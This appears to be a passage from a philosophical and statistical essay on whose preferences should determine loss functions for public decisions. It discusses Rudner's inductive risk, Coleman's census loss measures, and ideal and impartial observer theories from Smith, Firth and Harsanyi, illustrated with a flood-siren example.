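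Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who had developed the theory of testing that Fisher was attacking, both replied. Judging by the summaries and extracts in *R.A. Fisher* (2018), a blog post about the exchange, some of the argument was about history. Pearson denied that Russian ideas about science and five-year plans had suddenly arrived in Britain, and said that the original heresy had been his own. Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, traced the idea of attaching a loss to faulty judgements to Laplace and Gauss. He also made a more substantial point, which is hard to deny, that a purely probabilistic theory of tests has to consider the alternatives to a hypothesis and the probabilities of both kinds of error. When the designer of a test accepts more of one error to get less of the other, somebody has chosen a rate of exchange between them, even if they never write down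 a loss function.

John Tukey, whose test for loss functions Cohen and Zhang borrowed, tried to separate decisions from conclusions. Lakens (2022), in *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions*, summarises a dinner talk that Tukey gave in 1955 and published in 1960, in which he worried that decision theory would take over all of statistics. Tukey described a decision as a choice to "act for the present as if" something were true, given the stakes in a particular situation. Scientists accept a conclusion until unusually strong evidence contradicts it, and they are supposed to reach it without regard to the consequences of any particular action. A doctor may prescribe an antibiotic tonight, as if an infection were bacterial, without having concluded that it is.

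Esarey (2013), in *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, found the distinction clear enough as a description, but not clean enough to translate into different statistical methods. Kiefer (1977), in *The Foundations of Statistics Are There Any?*, doubted that it was fundamental. He accepted that a manufacturer has to act whether or not the evidence is convincing, while a scientist can make a weaker statement and wait. But he thought that treating the published result as the end of the problem was "dodging the issue", because the scientist still has to decide what experiment to run next.

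Kiefer is right that another decision follows, but it belongs to whoever runs the next experiment, and they can make it with their own preferences. It gives them no reason to build those preferences into a result that everyone else will read. Tukey's position is weakest on the standard a conclusion must meet. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* mentions two conventions, 95% confidence and the much stricter five standard deviations. The stricter one protects better against false discoveries, but scientists will take longer to recognise true ones. Choosing between the two standards seems to require some view of how bad each mistake is.

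### Must scientists accept hypotheses?

The philosopher Richard Rudner had already made that argument in general form in 1953. He said that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He concluded that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work.

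The formula for the siren illustrates the last steps. If wrongly declaring the drug safe is 999 times as bad as wrongly declaring it dangerous, one should accept that it is safe only when the probability that it is safe is above 0.999. If wrongly passing the buckles is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting them, a probability of 0.8 is enough. Philosophers now call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Manski quotes a 2022 verdict that the debate has largely ended, in that more and more philosophers of science regard values as inherent to scientific inquiry.

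Rudner's argument is convincing if scientists do accept hypotheses, but it leaves open whose values should set the standard. The company that sells the drug, the patient who takes it and the scientist who tests it could all weigh the two errors differently.

One way to keep all of these outside interests away would be to give science losses of its own. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a theory of "epistemic utilities", which measure the value of accepting hypotheses that are true and the cost of accepting false ones. Kyburg, who proposed to count them in "cogs", or units of cognition, thought that the idea failed, and used an example from the statistician Allan Birnbaum to show why. There are two rival hypotheses and three possible tests:

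| | Chance of wrongly rejecting the first hypothesis | Chance of wrongly rejecting the second |
|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0 | 0.10 |
| Test B | 0.10 | 0 |
| Test C | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Suppose every mistake carries a loss of one cog and a scientist likes A and B equally. The scientist must then like C just as much, because its expected losses are the same as those of choosing between A and B by tossing a coin. Yet it seems reasonable to prefer A or B to C, since each offers a chance of a result that is certain.

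Kyburg concluded that no notion of epistemic utility could bring the use of statistics in science into line with shopkeeping. That conclusion is stronger than the example supports. The example rules out assigning a fixed loss to every mistake, but a scientist who values certainty could give extra utility to a certain result and still satisfy the axioms. However, scientists may differ in how much they value certainty, a precise answer, or a simple theory, so Spencer's question would come up again among them.

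In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all, but should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. People who plan to give a batch of polio vaccine to children need to be surer that it contains no live virus than people who plan to give it to animals, so a scientist cannot accept or reject that hypothesis in a way that suits both. If the scientist reports a probability instead, each group can compare it with its own threshold.

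Lindley (1977), in *The distinction between inference and decision*, put the same point more generally. Every decision that depends on a given unknown quantity requires the same probabilities for it, whatever the losses, so someone can work out the probabilities once and each user can supply the losses later. In a late overview, *The philosophy of statistics*, Lindley (2000) still maintained that statistical inference rests on probability alone. Separating probabilities from losses in this way is probably the best defence of the personal view against the problem of unknown users, because nobody has to guess what those users want.

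Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.9 must accept a second hypothesis, that the probability really is 0.9, and that accepting it also requires a standard of evidence. Logically, Rudner's argument seems to fail. Savage and Jeffrey both treated probability as a degree of confidence. Someone can be 90% confident that a vaccine is safe without accepting any further claim about that number, just as they can be thirsty without having a view on how thirsty they are.

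But Rudner's answer is much stronger as a description of research. Before researchers can calculate a probability, they have to choose a model, decide which records to trust and decide when to stop checking. Freedman and colleagues disagreed with the Census Bureau about assumptions of this kind. Researchers can assign probabilities to a few such choices and average over them, but not to every choice. It is also reasonable to check an assumption more carefully when a mistake could kill someone. So researchers accept some assumptions and weigh possible errors before they report any probability.

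Another difficulty is that the probabilities are personal too. Kiefer thought it "lame" for a scientist to announce a conclusion that depended on their own prior beliefs. He quoted Lucien Le Cam's complaint that Bayesian statistics is meant for personal views and that "it does not provide any way of scientific discourse".

Savage had an answer to at least part of this. Critics had objected that nobody could say what would follow from asserting, for instance, that light travels at between 2.99 and 3.01 × 10<sup>10</sup> centimetres per second. Savage replied that no journal would publish such a bare assertion as research. Scientists publish a condensed account of what they observed, so that readers can act as though they had made the observations themselves, using their own prior beliefs and losses. Textbooks and handbooks make bare assertions, but anyone who needs more can look up the original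 research.

Manski goes further. When the data and credible assumptions cannot single out one theory, he wants researchers to report the range of predictions that remain possible, and planners to choose a policy without accepting any one theory. He criticises a common practice in medicine, where researchers recommend the existing treatment unless a trial rejects the hypothesis that the new one works equally well. Much as the Secretary favoured the traditional census count, this practice favours the existing treatment, whatever a particular patient stands to lose from each mistake.

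Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a precise probability that depends on a guess, but it can give users less guidance. If the evidence showed only that the chance of a flood was between 0.15 and 0.30, Ana would still want the siren and Ben still wouldn't. If the range were 0.05 to 0.30, Ben's choice would be the same, but Ana would need a further rule to decide.

### Results that different people can use

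When researchers write for people with different aims, a single best estimate often leaves out too much. Savage pointed out that if we acted as though our best estimates were true, few of us would buy life insurance for next year, because few of us expect to die so soon.

Mayo-Wilson (2026), in *Science as Social Choice*, proposes viewing estimates as summaries of data, which researchers with different interests can use for different purposes. One of Mayo-Wilson's examples shows how much this matters. Suppose you know that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 1/4 and 3/4, and you can toss it only once. The maximum likelihood estimate is the value that makes the observed result most probable, so it is 3/4 after heads and 1/4 after tails. It is a poor guess, because its expected squared error is 1/16 whatever the coin's true chance is, while the squared error from always guessing 1/2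 is never more than 1/16 and usually less.

But an estimate of 3/4 is a better summary than 1/2, even though it is a worse guess. A reader who sees 3/4 can tell that the coin landed heads and can use that fact with any prior beliefs and any losses, whereas 1/2 gives no information about the toss.

Statisticians call a summary *sufficient* if it leads to the same probabilities as the full data, whatever the reader believed beforehand. For ten tosses of a coin, the number of heads is sufficient. Readers with different losses can each use that number to reach the decision they would have reached from the complete list of tosses. But they must all accept the same model of the coin, because someone who suspected that the experimenter had swapped coins halfway through would want to see the list.

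Many users want advice as well as data. Hullman suggests that analysts who do not know the right utility function should examine the results across a class of functions, or compare a few plausible candidates. Cohen and Zhang did something like this for the census, and in the runs where absolute and squared error led to the same decision, nobody needed to choose between them.

Where the answer does change, an analyst can report the point where it changes. For the extra South African census, dividing the extra cost by the expected reduction in misallocation gives about 0.08, so better allocation alone would have justified the census if each misallocated rand did more than 0.08 rand of harm. Officials could then debate whether the harm was above or below 0.08 rand, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

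This approach depends on which functions go into the class. All the functions in the census and South African examples treat errors as either bad or harmless. If analysts also included the preferences of states that gain from an overcount, hardly any recommendation would hold across the whole class, but excluding those states' preferences would mean deciding in advance that some preferences do not count.

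Publishing is also not enough when people have to share one outcome. Mayo-Wilson notes that a researcher can publish several estimates from the same data but cannot give the same patient both the new treatment and the old one. This conflict is part of Mayo-Wilson's argument for choosing treatment groups at random. If the agency publishes a flood probability of 0.20, Ana can move her things upstairs and Ben can go back to sleep. But the valley, like the patient, can get only one action, because its single siren wakes both of them or neither. Whoever controls the siren needs one threshold, and therefore one view of how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed flood. On the personal view, the threshold should reflect the duty officer's own preferences. Ben might ask why that person's preferences should decide whether he sleeps, especially if the officer lives on a hill, out of the flood's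 reach.

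## Second view: the preferences of a disinterested judge, real or ideal

The second view is that a loss function for public use should represent the preferences of someone with no stake in the outcome. Ben complains that neither the flood nor the siren can reach the officer on the hill, but this also means that the officer has nothing to gain by siding with Ana or with Ben. We look for the same detachment in a judge or a referee. The disinterested person could be a real one whom an analyst can question, or an imagined one who knows more and has fewer prejudices than any real person.

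### Questioning someone with no stake

Coleman offers the real person as an answer to Spencer. An analyst questions a decision-maker who cares only about the overall accuracy of a set of population figures, and fits a loss function to the answers. If P is the predicted population of an area and A is its true population, the loss has the form

|P − A|<sup>p</sup> × A<sup>q</sup>,

where p is positive and q is negative. The number p controls how fast the loss grows with the error, and q controls how far the size of a place excuses it. An error of 500 matters a great deal in a town of 1,000 people and hardly at all in a city of a million. Coleman also wants p + q to be positive, which makes the same percentage error worse in a larger place.

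The analyst shows the decision-maker pairs of numbers, each consisting of an error and a true population, and asks how acceptable each pair is, from 0% to 100%. The loss is 100 minus the rating. Taking logarithms gives

log loss = p × log |P − A| + q × log A + a constant,

so ordinary linear regression can estimate p and q. Suppose that Cora and Dan, who have no connection with any of the areas, give these ratings:

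| Error | True population | Cora's rating | Cora's loss | Dan's rating | Dan's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 95% | 5 | 95% | 5 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 80% | 20 | 90% | 10 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 90% | 10 | 95% | 5 |

Doubling the error multiplies Cora's loss by four, so her p is 2. Doubling the population halves her loss, so her q is −1. Dan's q is also −1, but his loss only doubles when the error doubles, so his p is 1. His p + q is 0, so he minds a 1% error equally wherever it happens. Coleman would take this to mean that either the formula is wrong for Dan or his preferences break the condition on p + q. Coleman accepts that such preferences may be reasonable in some contexts.

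The ratings are not yet von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Ana's numbers came from her choices between lotteries, but nobody has asked Cora whether a sure loss of 10 is as bad as an even chance of 0 or 20, or whether a loss of 10 in each of two towns is as bad as a loss of 20 in one. Coleman assumes the latter by adding up the losses across areas. An analyst could settle both questions with a longer interview. The method also treats an overcount and an undercount of the same size as equally bad. Coleman admits that this is a real restriction, and gives the example of William Tell, who would much rather shoot an inch above the apple than an inch below it.

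### Two measures without a favourite

A longer interview would not make Cora and Dan agree, and one of Coleman's own examples shows how much their disagreement can matter. Six places have true populations between 100 and 100,000, and three sets of predictions miss them by different percentages:

| True population | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2% | 1% | 3% |
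| 50,000, 10,000, 5,000 and 1,000 | 2% each | 1% each | 1.7% each |
| 100 | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| **Mean percentage error** | 2 | 2.5 | 1.97 |
| **Mean Webster loss** | 11.08 | 2.9 | 18.19 |

Dan's loss function is the mean percentage error. Cora's is the Webster loss, (P − A)² / A, which Cohen and Zhang used under another name as their count loss. Scenario 3 is the best and Scenario 2 the worst by Dan's loss function, and the reverse is true by Cora's.

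Scenario 2 halves the error in every place except the smallest, where the prediction is wrong by 10 people instead of 2. Those 8 extra people make it the worst scenario by mean percentage error. A miscounted resident of the village adds a thousand times as much to this measure as a miscounted resident of the largest city, because percentage errors in all six places have equal weight. The Webster loss gives a 1% error in the city a thousand times the weight of a 1% error in the village. Simply adding up the errors gives totals of 3,322, 1,670 and 4,124 people for the three scenarios, which is the same ranking as Cora's, so her squaring does not cause the reversal.

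Neither measure favours any place by name, and a judge with no stake could sincerely choose either. Dan might think of each place as a community that has to plan its own school and clinic, while Cora might think that every resident should count the same. Having no stake removes one bad reason for choosing the weights, but it doesn't determine them. Cora and Dan still have to decide whether people or places are the units that matter. Coleman's condition on p + q rules out Dan's answer before the interview begins.

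Coleman warns that the method can be manipulated. Forecasters can choose p and q to make their own forecasts look better, so whoever produced Scenario 3 would presumably recommend percentages. A decision-maker who cares mainly about places of a certain size can make the figures worse for places of other sizes. Coleman therefore wants only disinterested parties to use the method. But we can't tell from the ratings alone who is disinterested, since an official from a big city and a person who believes that all residents count equally might give the same answers. Even Coleman's example of an impartial decision-maker is an investor whose profits depend on the errors. This investor may not favour any town, but profits are a poor measure of how much a miscount harms the people who live there.

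Coleman expects the members of one organisation to have similar preferences, because colleagues influence each other and like-minded people join. That would make the analyst's job easier, but the agreement might come from shared training rather than insight. People from different organisations may differ, for instance in how much inaccuracy they accept in small areas. These differences matter only if their loss functions rank the predictions differently. Somebody then has to decide how much weight each judge gets, and Coleman concedes that this makes the problem subjective again.

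### A fixed rule in place of a judge

When the figures are used to allocate seats or money, Coleman would use the Webster loss instead of a judge's preferences. It comes from the Webster–Sainte-Laguë rule for allocating legislative seats, which meets many criteria of fairness, including being as likely to favour large areas as small ones. The loss also has a statistical justification. If every resident adds an independent error of the same typical size, the expected squared error grows in proportion to the population, so dividing by A makes the expected loss the same for large and small places.

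A fixed rule also has a practical advantage. In 1991 the Secretary of Commerce worried that officials could work out who would gain before they chose a method. They can't do this with a rule that everyone adopted years earlier. Coleman reasonably adds that a convention can be good in general even if it does badly in some cases.

However, countries can choose from several apportionment rules, and Coleman recounts that Spencer worked out loss functions for a number of them in 1985. The loss function for Hamilton's method depends only on the size of the error, not on the size of the place. The one for Hill's method, which Congress has used since 1941, divides the squared error by the predicted figure rather than the true one. Of the rules Coleman considers, only Webster's fits all of Coleman's assumptions, but Congress chose Hill's. Whichever rule a country uses, the rule gets its authority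 from a law or an agreement, which may be a perfectly good source, rather than from a disinterested judge.

### Adam Smith's spectator

The idea of settling a conflict from a bystander's point of view is much older than loss functions. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argued that we approve of someone's feelings when we imagine ourselves in their situation and find we would feel the same. He thought that we also learn to view our own conduct as others do, because we see them judging us. His standard for these judgements is what an "impartial spectator" would feel.

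Smith's spectator is usually an ordinary person who happens to have no connection with the dispute, as Frazer (2016) points out in *Natural and Artificial Impartiality*, although many modern readers treat the spectator as a fiction. Frazer calls this bystander's impartiality *natural* because it takes no effort when there is no reason to favour anyone. The parties themselves need *artificial impartiality*, since they have to try to imagine having no stake. Frazer thinks political philosophers have relied too much on the artificial kind, and that real bystanders would often make fair judgements more easily. Coleman's decision-maker would be one of these bystanders.

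But Frazer does not think that having no stake is enough. A bystander may take a liking to one side for no clear reason, and parents are bad at judging fights between their own child and someone else's, even though they aren't in the fight themselves. Frazer also imagines saints who want only to follow impartial principles, and observes that they could still come into conflict because they might interpret impartiality differently. Cora and Dan have a small conflict of this kind.

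Smith knew that real bystanders are often ignorant or biased. As Ben-Moshe explains in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Smith thought that people want to deserve praise as well as to receive it, so when they notice that the spectators around them are unreliable, they imagine a fairer and better-informed one. From that spectator's position, each of us can see that we are just "one of the multitude" and no better than anyone else.

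Smith's book leaves unclear whether all societies would imagine the same spectator. Smith remarked that manners admired in Russia would seem rude at the French court, and that a nobleman considered miserly in Poland would seem extravagant in Amsterdam. He thought each style usually suited its own country. Yet he also described the spectator as "the representative of mankind". Ben-Moshe proposes two stages to reconcile these ideas. A society first develops a spectator who applies its own standards fairly. People then learn more about those whom the society ignores, imagine their situation and eventually see their interests as equal to everyone else's. The result is a universal spectator who limits what local standards can permit.

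Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In 1788 Newton described what he had learned from living among Africans, and accused defenders of the slave trade of being misinformed about them. He also asked readers to imagine being a captive who had never seen the sea and expected to be eaten by the crew.

This universal spectator would help with loss functions by ruling out some weights. The spectator would reject a census loss function that ignored errors in counting Black residents, and a siren policy that gave no weight to Ben's sleep. But Ben-Moshe deliberately leaves room for local standards within these limits. Cora's and Dan's functions both fall within them, as does any policy that gives some weight to both Ana and Ben.

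### Firth's ideal observer

The American philosopher Roderick Firth wanted a stricter standard. In a 1952 article he proposed that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Firth hoped to show that moral statements do not change their meaning with the speaker, as "I am hungry" does. His ideal observer has six characteristics:

- *Omniscient about non-ethical facts*: the observer knows everything except what is right and wrong. Including ethical facts would make the definition circular.
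- *Omnipercipient*: the observer can vividly imagine any of these facts, including what a flood is like for the person in it.
- *Disinterested*: the observer is "entirely lacking in particular interests", and so does not care about Texas because it is Texas, or about Ana because she is Ana.
- *Dispassionate*: the observer is free of emotions that would distort judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) quotes an even stronger version, "incapable of experiencing any emotions at all".
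- *Consistent*: the observer always reacts in the same way to the same case.
- *Otherwise normal*: in every other respect the observer is an ordinary human being.

Kawall (2013) explains that people often judge badly because they have false beliefs, lack information, favour themselves or contradict themselves, and that each ideal trait in a list like this one removes one of these faults.

Firth's list of the ideal observer's qualities leaves out love and compassion. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes Firth's reason, that these virtues may make someone a better person without making them a better judge. They help a judge only because they tend to go with knowledge and disinterestedness, which Firth had already included. Critics replied that someone with no emotions and no particular interests sounds indifferent, and wondered why we should trust such a person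 on moral questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article describes the difficulty of fixing this by adding compassion and practical wisdom. If we keep adding good qualities, the ideal observer becomes whoever always gets the right answer, and we learn nothing about what that answer is.

Campbell prefers an observer who is informed, rational and benevolent, and who has no traits beyond the minimum these require. Benevolence here means caring impartially, and for its own sake, about the welfare of every conscious creature. This observer leads Campbell to a form of utilitarianism in which only welfare matters in itself. Campbell says this observer shares nothing with Firth's except perhaps a certain kind of rationality, though the two theories have the same name. Anyone who thinks that promises or desert also matter in themselves would have to reject Campbell's observer from the start, because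 the observer's benevolence already rules that view out.

We also need a way to find out what an ideal observer would prefer. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall, 2006) discusses a worry that the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord raised on behalf of David Hume. If people disagree about the effects of an action, they will disagree just as much about how an omniscient observer would react to those effects, so the observer gives them no common standard. Kawall replies that we can predict how something will react without sharing its point of view, just as we can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. Our predictions can also be reliable without being certain. For example, we have good reason to think that an ideal observer would react badly to torture.

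This reply works for torture because almost any observer we can imagine would react the same way. It is much less reassuring when the observer must choose a number. In the earlier example, a supra decision maker who gave Ana's and Ben's losses equal weight had a threshold of 0.25, and one who gave Ben's a third of the weight had a threshold of 0.175. Nobody has a reliable record of predicting which threshold an ideal observer would choose, and no evidence would show that a prediction was wrong.

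### Would ideal observers agree?

Firth's definition refers to *any* ideal observer, so an act is right or wrong under it only if all possible ideal observers would react alike. If one approved of the act and another disapproved, it would be neither right nor wrong. Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, questioned whether ideal observers would all agree in a 1955 exchange with Firth, but he also saw merits in the theory. Kawall quotes his long list of them, which includes explaining why we value advice from knowledgeable and impartial people, and why we abandon our earlier opinions when we realise that they came from ignorance or self-interest.

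The most likely source of disagreement is the last item on Firth's list, that the judge be otherwise normal. Normal people differ in temperament and upbringing, and two of them could become omniscient and disinterested without becoming alike. Kawall's account of the other traits supports the same conclusion. Removing ignorance and bias would not remove preferences that did not depend on them. Ben's dislike of false alarms could be a mistake if he has misjudged the danger, but it need not be. Cora and Dan have the same table and agree on the facts, and more information about the six places would not settle whether to count places or people.

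Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, reports two responses to the worry that ideal observers could disagree. Thomas Carson accepted in 1984 that they might, and adapted the theory to allow for it. Taliaferro argued in 1988 that there was no reason to suppose that they would. The history of the slave trade gives Taliaferro's side some support, since the trade's defenders relied on false beliefs about Africans and had money at stake. Much moral disagreement might disappear if people lost such beliefs and interests. But this only shows that ideal observers would disagree less than we do, not that they would agree completely.

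Carson's position leads to a compromise, which Ben-Moshe adopts in a different form. If all ideal observers agree on some moral questions but not on others, only the questions they agree on have objectively correct answers. This view seems the most plausible, but it does not help much with loss functions. Ideal observers would probably agree that a missed flood is worse than a false alarm, and that an agency should not ignore anyone's losses. But to set a threshold, the agency needs to know *how much* worse a missed flood is, and careful, impartial people differ on questions of this kind.

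Some philosophers argue that ethics can be objective even if people would still disagree under ideal conditions. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's theory can explain how people genuinely disagree. On Firth's analysis, when Ana calls the siren right and Ben calls it wrong, they are talking about the same observers and cannot both be correct. *An Alternative to Relativism* defends rejecting relativism while accepting that some disagreements would persist among fully informed people who reason without error. Both positions may be right about what moral statements mean. But the agency needs a single threshold, and knowing that Ana and Ben disagree about the same thing doesn't provide one.

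### Your own fully informed self

Another approach idealises the person whose good is in question instead of an outside judge. In the 1980s the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for you is what a fully informed and rational version of yourself would want you to want, if they were in your place. In one of his examples, a traveller who feels ill longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. His informed self would want him to want water.

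This view is attractive because it corrects people's mistakes without imposing anyone else's values on them. Suppose Ben wants the siren to stay silent at a forecast of 0.20 because he believes a flood would stop at his garden wall. If he learned it would reach his bedroom, he might share Ana's losses of 1 and 9, and their conflict over the siren would disappear. Loss functions that represent informed preferences are surely better than ones that represent preferences based on a mistake like Ben's.

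Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Sobel's *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) describes Smith's fully rational person as someone who has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Smith adds that the person must not be suffering from depression or a similar condition, and must want their desires to form a coherent and justified whole.

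Looking back on the book in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Michael Smith (2024) recalls that we should treat this ideal self as an adviser, not as a model to copy. In the siren example, a fully informed Ana would already know whether the river was going to flood, so she would have no use for a forecast or a threshold, but she could still advise the real Ana on how bad each outcome would be. Michael Smith suggests multiplying the ideal self's values for the outcomes by the real person's expectations. This is in effect the expected utility rule with better-informed utilities, and it would solve the same problem for Firth's observer, who also knows whether the river will flood.

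David Sobel and Connie Rosati both attacked the idea of a fully informed self in the mid-1990s. Sobel doubted that one person could know what every possible life is like. Living in a sheltered religious community, for example, partly consists in not knowing much about the alternatives, so someone who has experienced them all cannot also know that life as its members do. Experiencing the lives one after another does not help, because the earlier ones will affect the later ones. A defender can imagine giving the person amnesia between lives and restoring all the memories at the end. But whoever then compares the memories must have a particular character, and the comparison may depend on that character.

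Rosati objected that a person who had been through all this might be so different from me that I would have no reason to accept their opinion. Railton's version partly meets this objection because it relies on what my informed self wants for me as I am, rather than for themselves. If I like quiet evenings, my informed self can want me to have them even if they now find such evenings dull. This works as long as my informed self still cares about me. Someone with vastly more knowledge might pity me or lose interest in my projects.

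We can also require the observer to know less. Campbell, for example, requires knowledge of only the relevant facts. Someone choosing a career or a religion may need to understand very different lives, but Ben can work out how much he minds a false alarm if he knows how deep the water would be, how loud the siren is and how tired he would feel the next day. Sobel's and Rosati's objections are therefore strong against a general theory of the good life but much weaker against using informed preferences about floods.

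### Informed people who still want different things

Ben may still want silence when he knows all this. Michael Smith's book tried to go further than Railton by arguing that our reasons depend on desires that *all* fully rational people would share. Otherwise, he thought, a person's reasons would depend on whatever desires they happened to start with, which seemed too arbitrary to justify anything.

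Sobel's 1999 paper disputes this claim. Some people will prefer wine and others beer, however well informed they are. Smith had replied that tastes are part of a person's circumstances, so someone who likes beer can agree that, if they liked wine, they would have a reason to go to the bar with the good wine. Sobel accepts this reply for tastes, but argues that people also have ideals, which they would not want to give up even if their desires changed. In an example Sobel takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, someone who dislikes spinach is happy to eat it if they come to like it, whereas someone who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even if they come to enjoy it. For the claim to hold, fully rational people would have to agree on which of their preferences are mere tastes and on all their ideals, including personal ones such as whether to dress fashionably. Sobel sees no good reason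 to expect this.

Even the agreement that Smith hoped for might not help the valley. Sobel explains that Smith means agreement between desires about oneself. People who each want only their own pleasure agree in this sense, but they still conflict when each wants the larger slice of cake. North and South could likewise agree perfectly that a state should want as much federal money as it can get, and still compete for it. If Ben's dislike of the siren is treated as a taste, fully rational people could all agree that he has a reason to want silence and that Ana has a reason to want the siren, but their agreement would not help the duty officer decide.

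Michael Smith now thinks the book's argument led to a dead end. He still believes that morality is objective and that what is desirable depends on what an ideal version of us would desire. But he now tries to derive the content of morality from the nature of agents, as beings who can know the world and satisfy their desires in it. He thinks this nature gives all reflective agents certain duties. Such duties might forbid some policies, but it is hard to see how they could determine whether a missed flood is nine times as bad as a false alarm or only one and a half times as bad.

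### Does idealisation say whose preferences to use?

David Enoch raised a difficulty for all these theories. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, part of his debate with Sobel, points out that philosophers who base moral facts on our responses rarely count all of our actual responses. They privilege some, and they need a reason for doing so. We trust a calibrated thermometer more because there is a real temperature for it to measure. But on Firth's theory the ideal observer has no independent right answer to detect, since the observer's reaction is what makes an answer right. Firth therefore cannot prefer better-informed judges for the usual reason, that they are more likely to be correct.

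Defenders of Adam Smith's version, at least as Ben-Moshe develops it, can reply that people already correct for ignorance and bias, because they want to deserve approval and notice that real spectators are unreliable. The ideal extends a practice that they have their own reasons to follow. This seems a good defence of requiring the judge to be informed and impartial. Sobel's side can defend informed preferences in a similar way. Ben, for example, wants to sleep in a dry house, so he would want someone to correct his mistake about the garden wall.

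But both replies justify improving a point of view that somebody already has, without showing which point of view to start from. Railton's theory idealises Ana and Ben separately, so the informed Ana and the informed Ben may still have thresholds of 0.10 and 0.40. Firth's theory starts from a normal human being, and the observer's weights will depend on which one we imagine. Campbell avoids this by giving the observer hardly any psychology apart from benevolence, but then the answer comes from the decision to count only welfare. In each case, Spencer could ask again whose preferences these are.

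This objection is limited, because an agency that consulted informed and disinterested people would still avoid many bad decisions. These people would correct Ben's mistake about the wall, notice if the loss function left someone out, and resist a forecaster who wanted to measure success in whatever way made the forecasts look best. But being informed and disinterested would not be enough for them to agree on how to weigh Ben's sleep against Ana's safety. The economist John Harsanyi thought that a chooser with an equal chance of turning out to be Ana or Ben could get these weights from self-interest.

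## Third view: the preferences of someone who might turn out to be anyone

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagined a man who prefers capitalism because he is rich under it, while under socialism he would be a minor official at best. We wouldn't call his preference a moral judgement. Harsanyi thought it would become one if the man chose between the two systems without knowing his place in either, and assumed he had an equal chance of being anyone in society. He could still care only about himself, but since he might be anyone, he would have to consider how everyone fares.

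On this view, a loss function for public use should represent the preferences of an *impartial observer*, the economists' term for someone who might turn out to be anyone. Harsanyi's observer has ordinary interests but does not know whose they will be, whereas Firth's ideal observer has no particular interests.

Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, traces the idea to a single paragraph that the economist William Vickrey published in 1945. Vickrey's chooser compares economies on the assumption of "an equal chance of landing in the shoes of each member", but keeps his own tastes. Harsanyi's first version, in 1953, took two pages, used no symbols and was not clearly different from Vickrey's. In a 1955 footnote he added that the observer must also take on each person's attitudes and tastes, and in 1977 he restated the argument more formally. The 1955 addition matters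 because people want different things. If a dormitory plans to serve a lot of fish, we need to know whether the students who live there like fish, not whether the observer does.

### From equal chances to average utility

The observer ranks options such as "being Ana during a false alarm" and "being Ben in an unwarned flood", as well as lotteries over them. Harsanyi makes three main assumptions about this ranking:

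- *Equal chance*: the observer treats a policy that affects n people as a lottery with a 1/n chance of being each of them.
- *Acceptance*: when comparing two situations for the same person, the observer adopts that person's own preferences. While imagining being Ben, the observer prefers whatever Ben prefers.
- *Expected utility*: the observer's ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

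The theorem about utility now applies, because there is a single chooser whose preferences cover everyone's situations. We can therefore assign a number v(x, i) to being person i in situation x, and the observer will rank lotteries by their expected number. The value of situation x for society is

W(x) = (1/n) × v(x, 1) + (1/n) × v(x, 2) + … + (1/n) × v(x, n).

By acceptance, the numbers for being Ana rank her situations, and lotteries over them, exactly as she does, so they are one of her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions. The same is true of everyone else's numbers. W is therefore the average of people's utilities, and the observer prefers the policy with the highest W.

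Suppose a third person, Eva, also lives in the valley. She is ill and sleeps on the ground floor. The observer assigns a utility of 25 to the best option, a quiet night as Ana or Ben, and 0 to the worst, an unwarned flood as Eva. The observer considers a quiet night as Eva exactly as good as a 60% chance of a quiet night as Ana and a 40% chance of an unwarned flood as Eva, so a quiet night as Eva gets 0.6 × 25 = 15. Similar comparisons give the other utilities. The last two columns give the expected utility of each act when the chance of a flood is 0.20.

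| | Quiet night | False alarm | Warned flood | Unwarned flood | Siren | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being Ana | 25 | 24 | 14 | 5 | 22 | 21 |
| Being Ben | 25 | 21 | 16 | 10 | 20 | 22 |
| Being Eva | 15 | 13 | 10 | 0 | 12.4 | 12 |
| **Average** | | | | | **18.13** | **18.33** |

Ana and Eva both want the siren, but the observer chooses silence because Ben gains 2 from it, while Ana and Eva together lose only 1.4. The three people's losses add up to 7 for a false alarm and 25 for a missed flood, so the observer would sound the siren at any forecast above 7 / 32, or about 0.22.

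The duty officer now has a threshold, which Ana's, Ben's and Eva's separate preferences could not provide. The threshold depends on the observer's answers to questions about being one person rather than another, and people disagree about whether every observer would answer them the same way.

### Where the equal chances come from

Harsanyi offers two justifications for the 1/n. One is the principle of indifference, under which someone with no reason to think any possibility more likely than another should treat them all as equally likely. The other is the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight.

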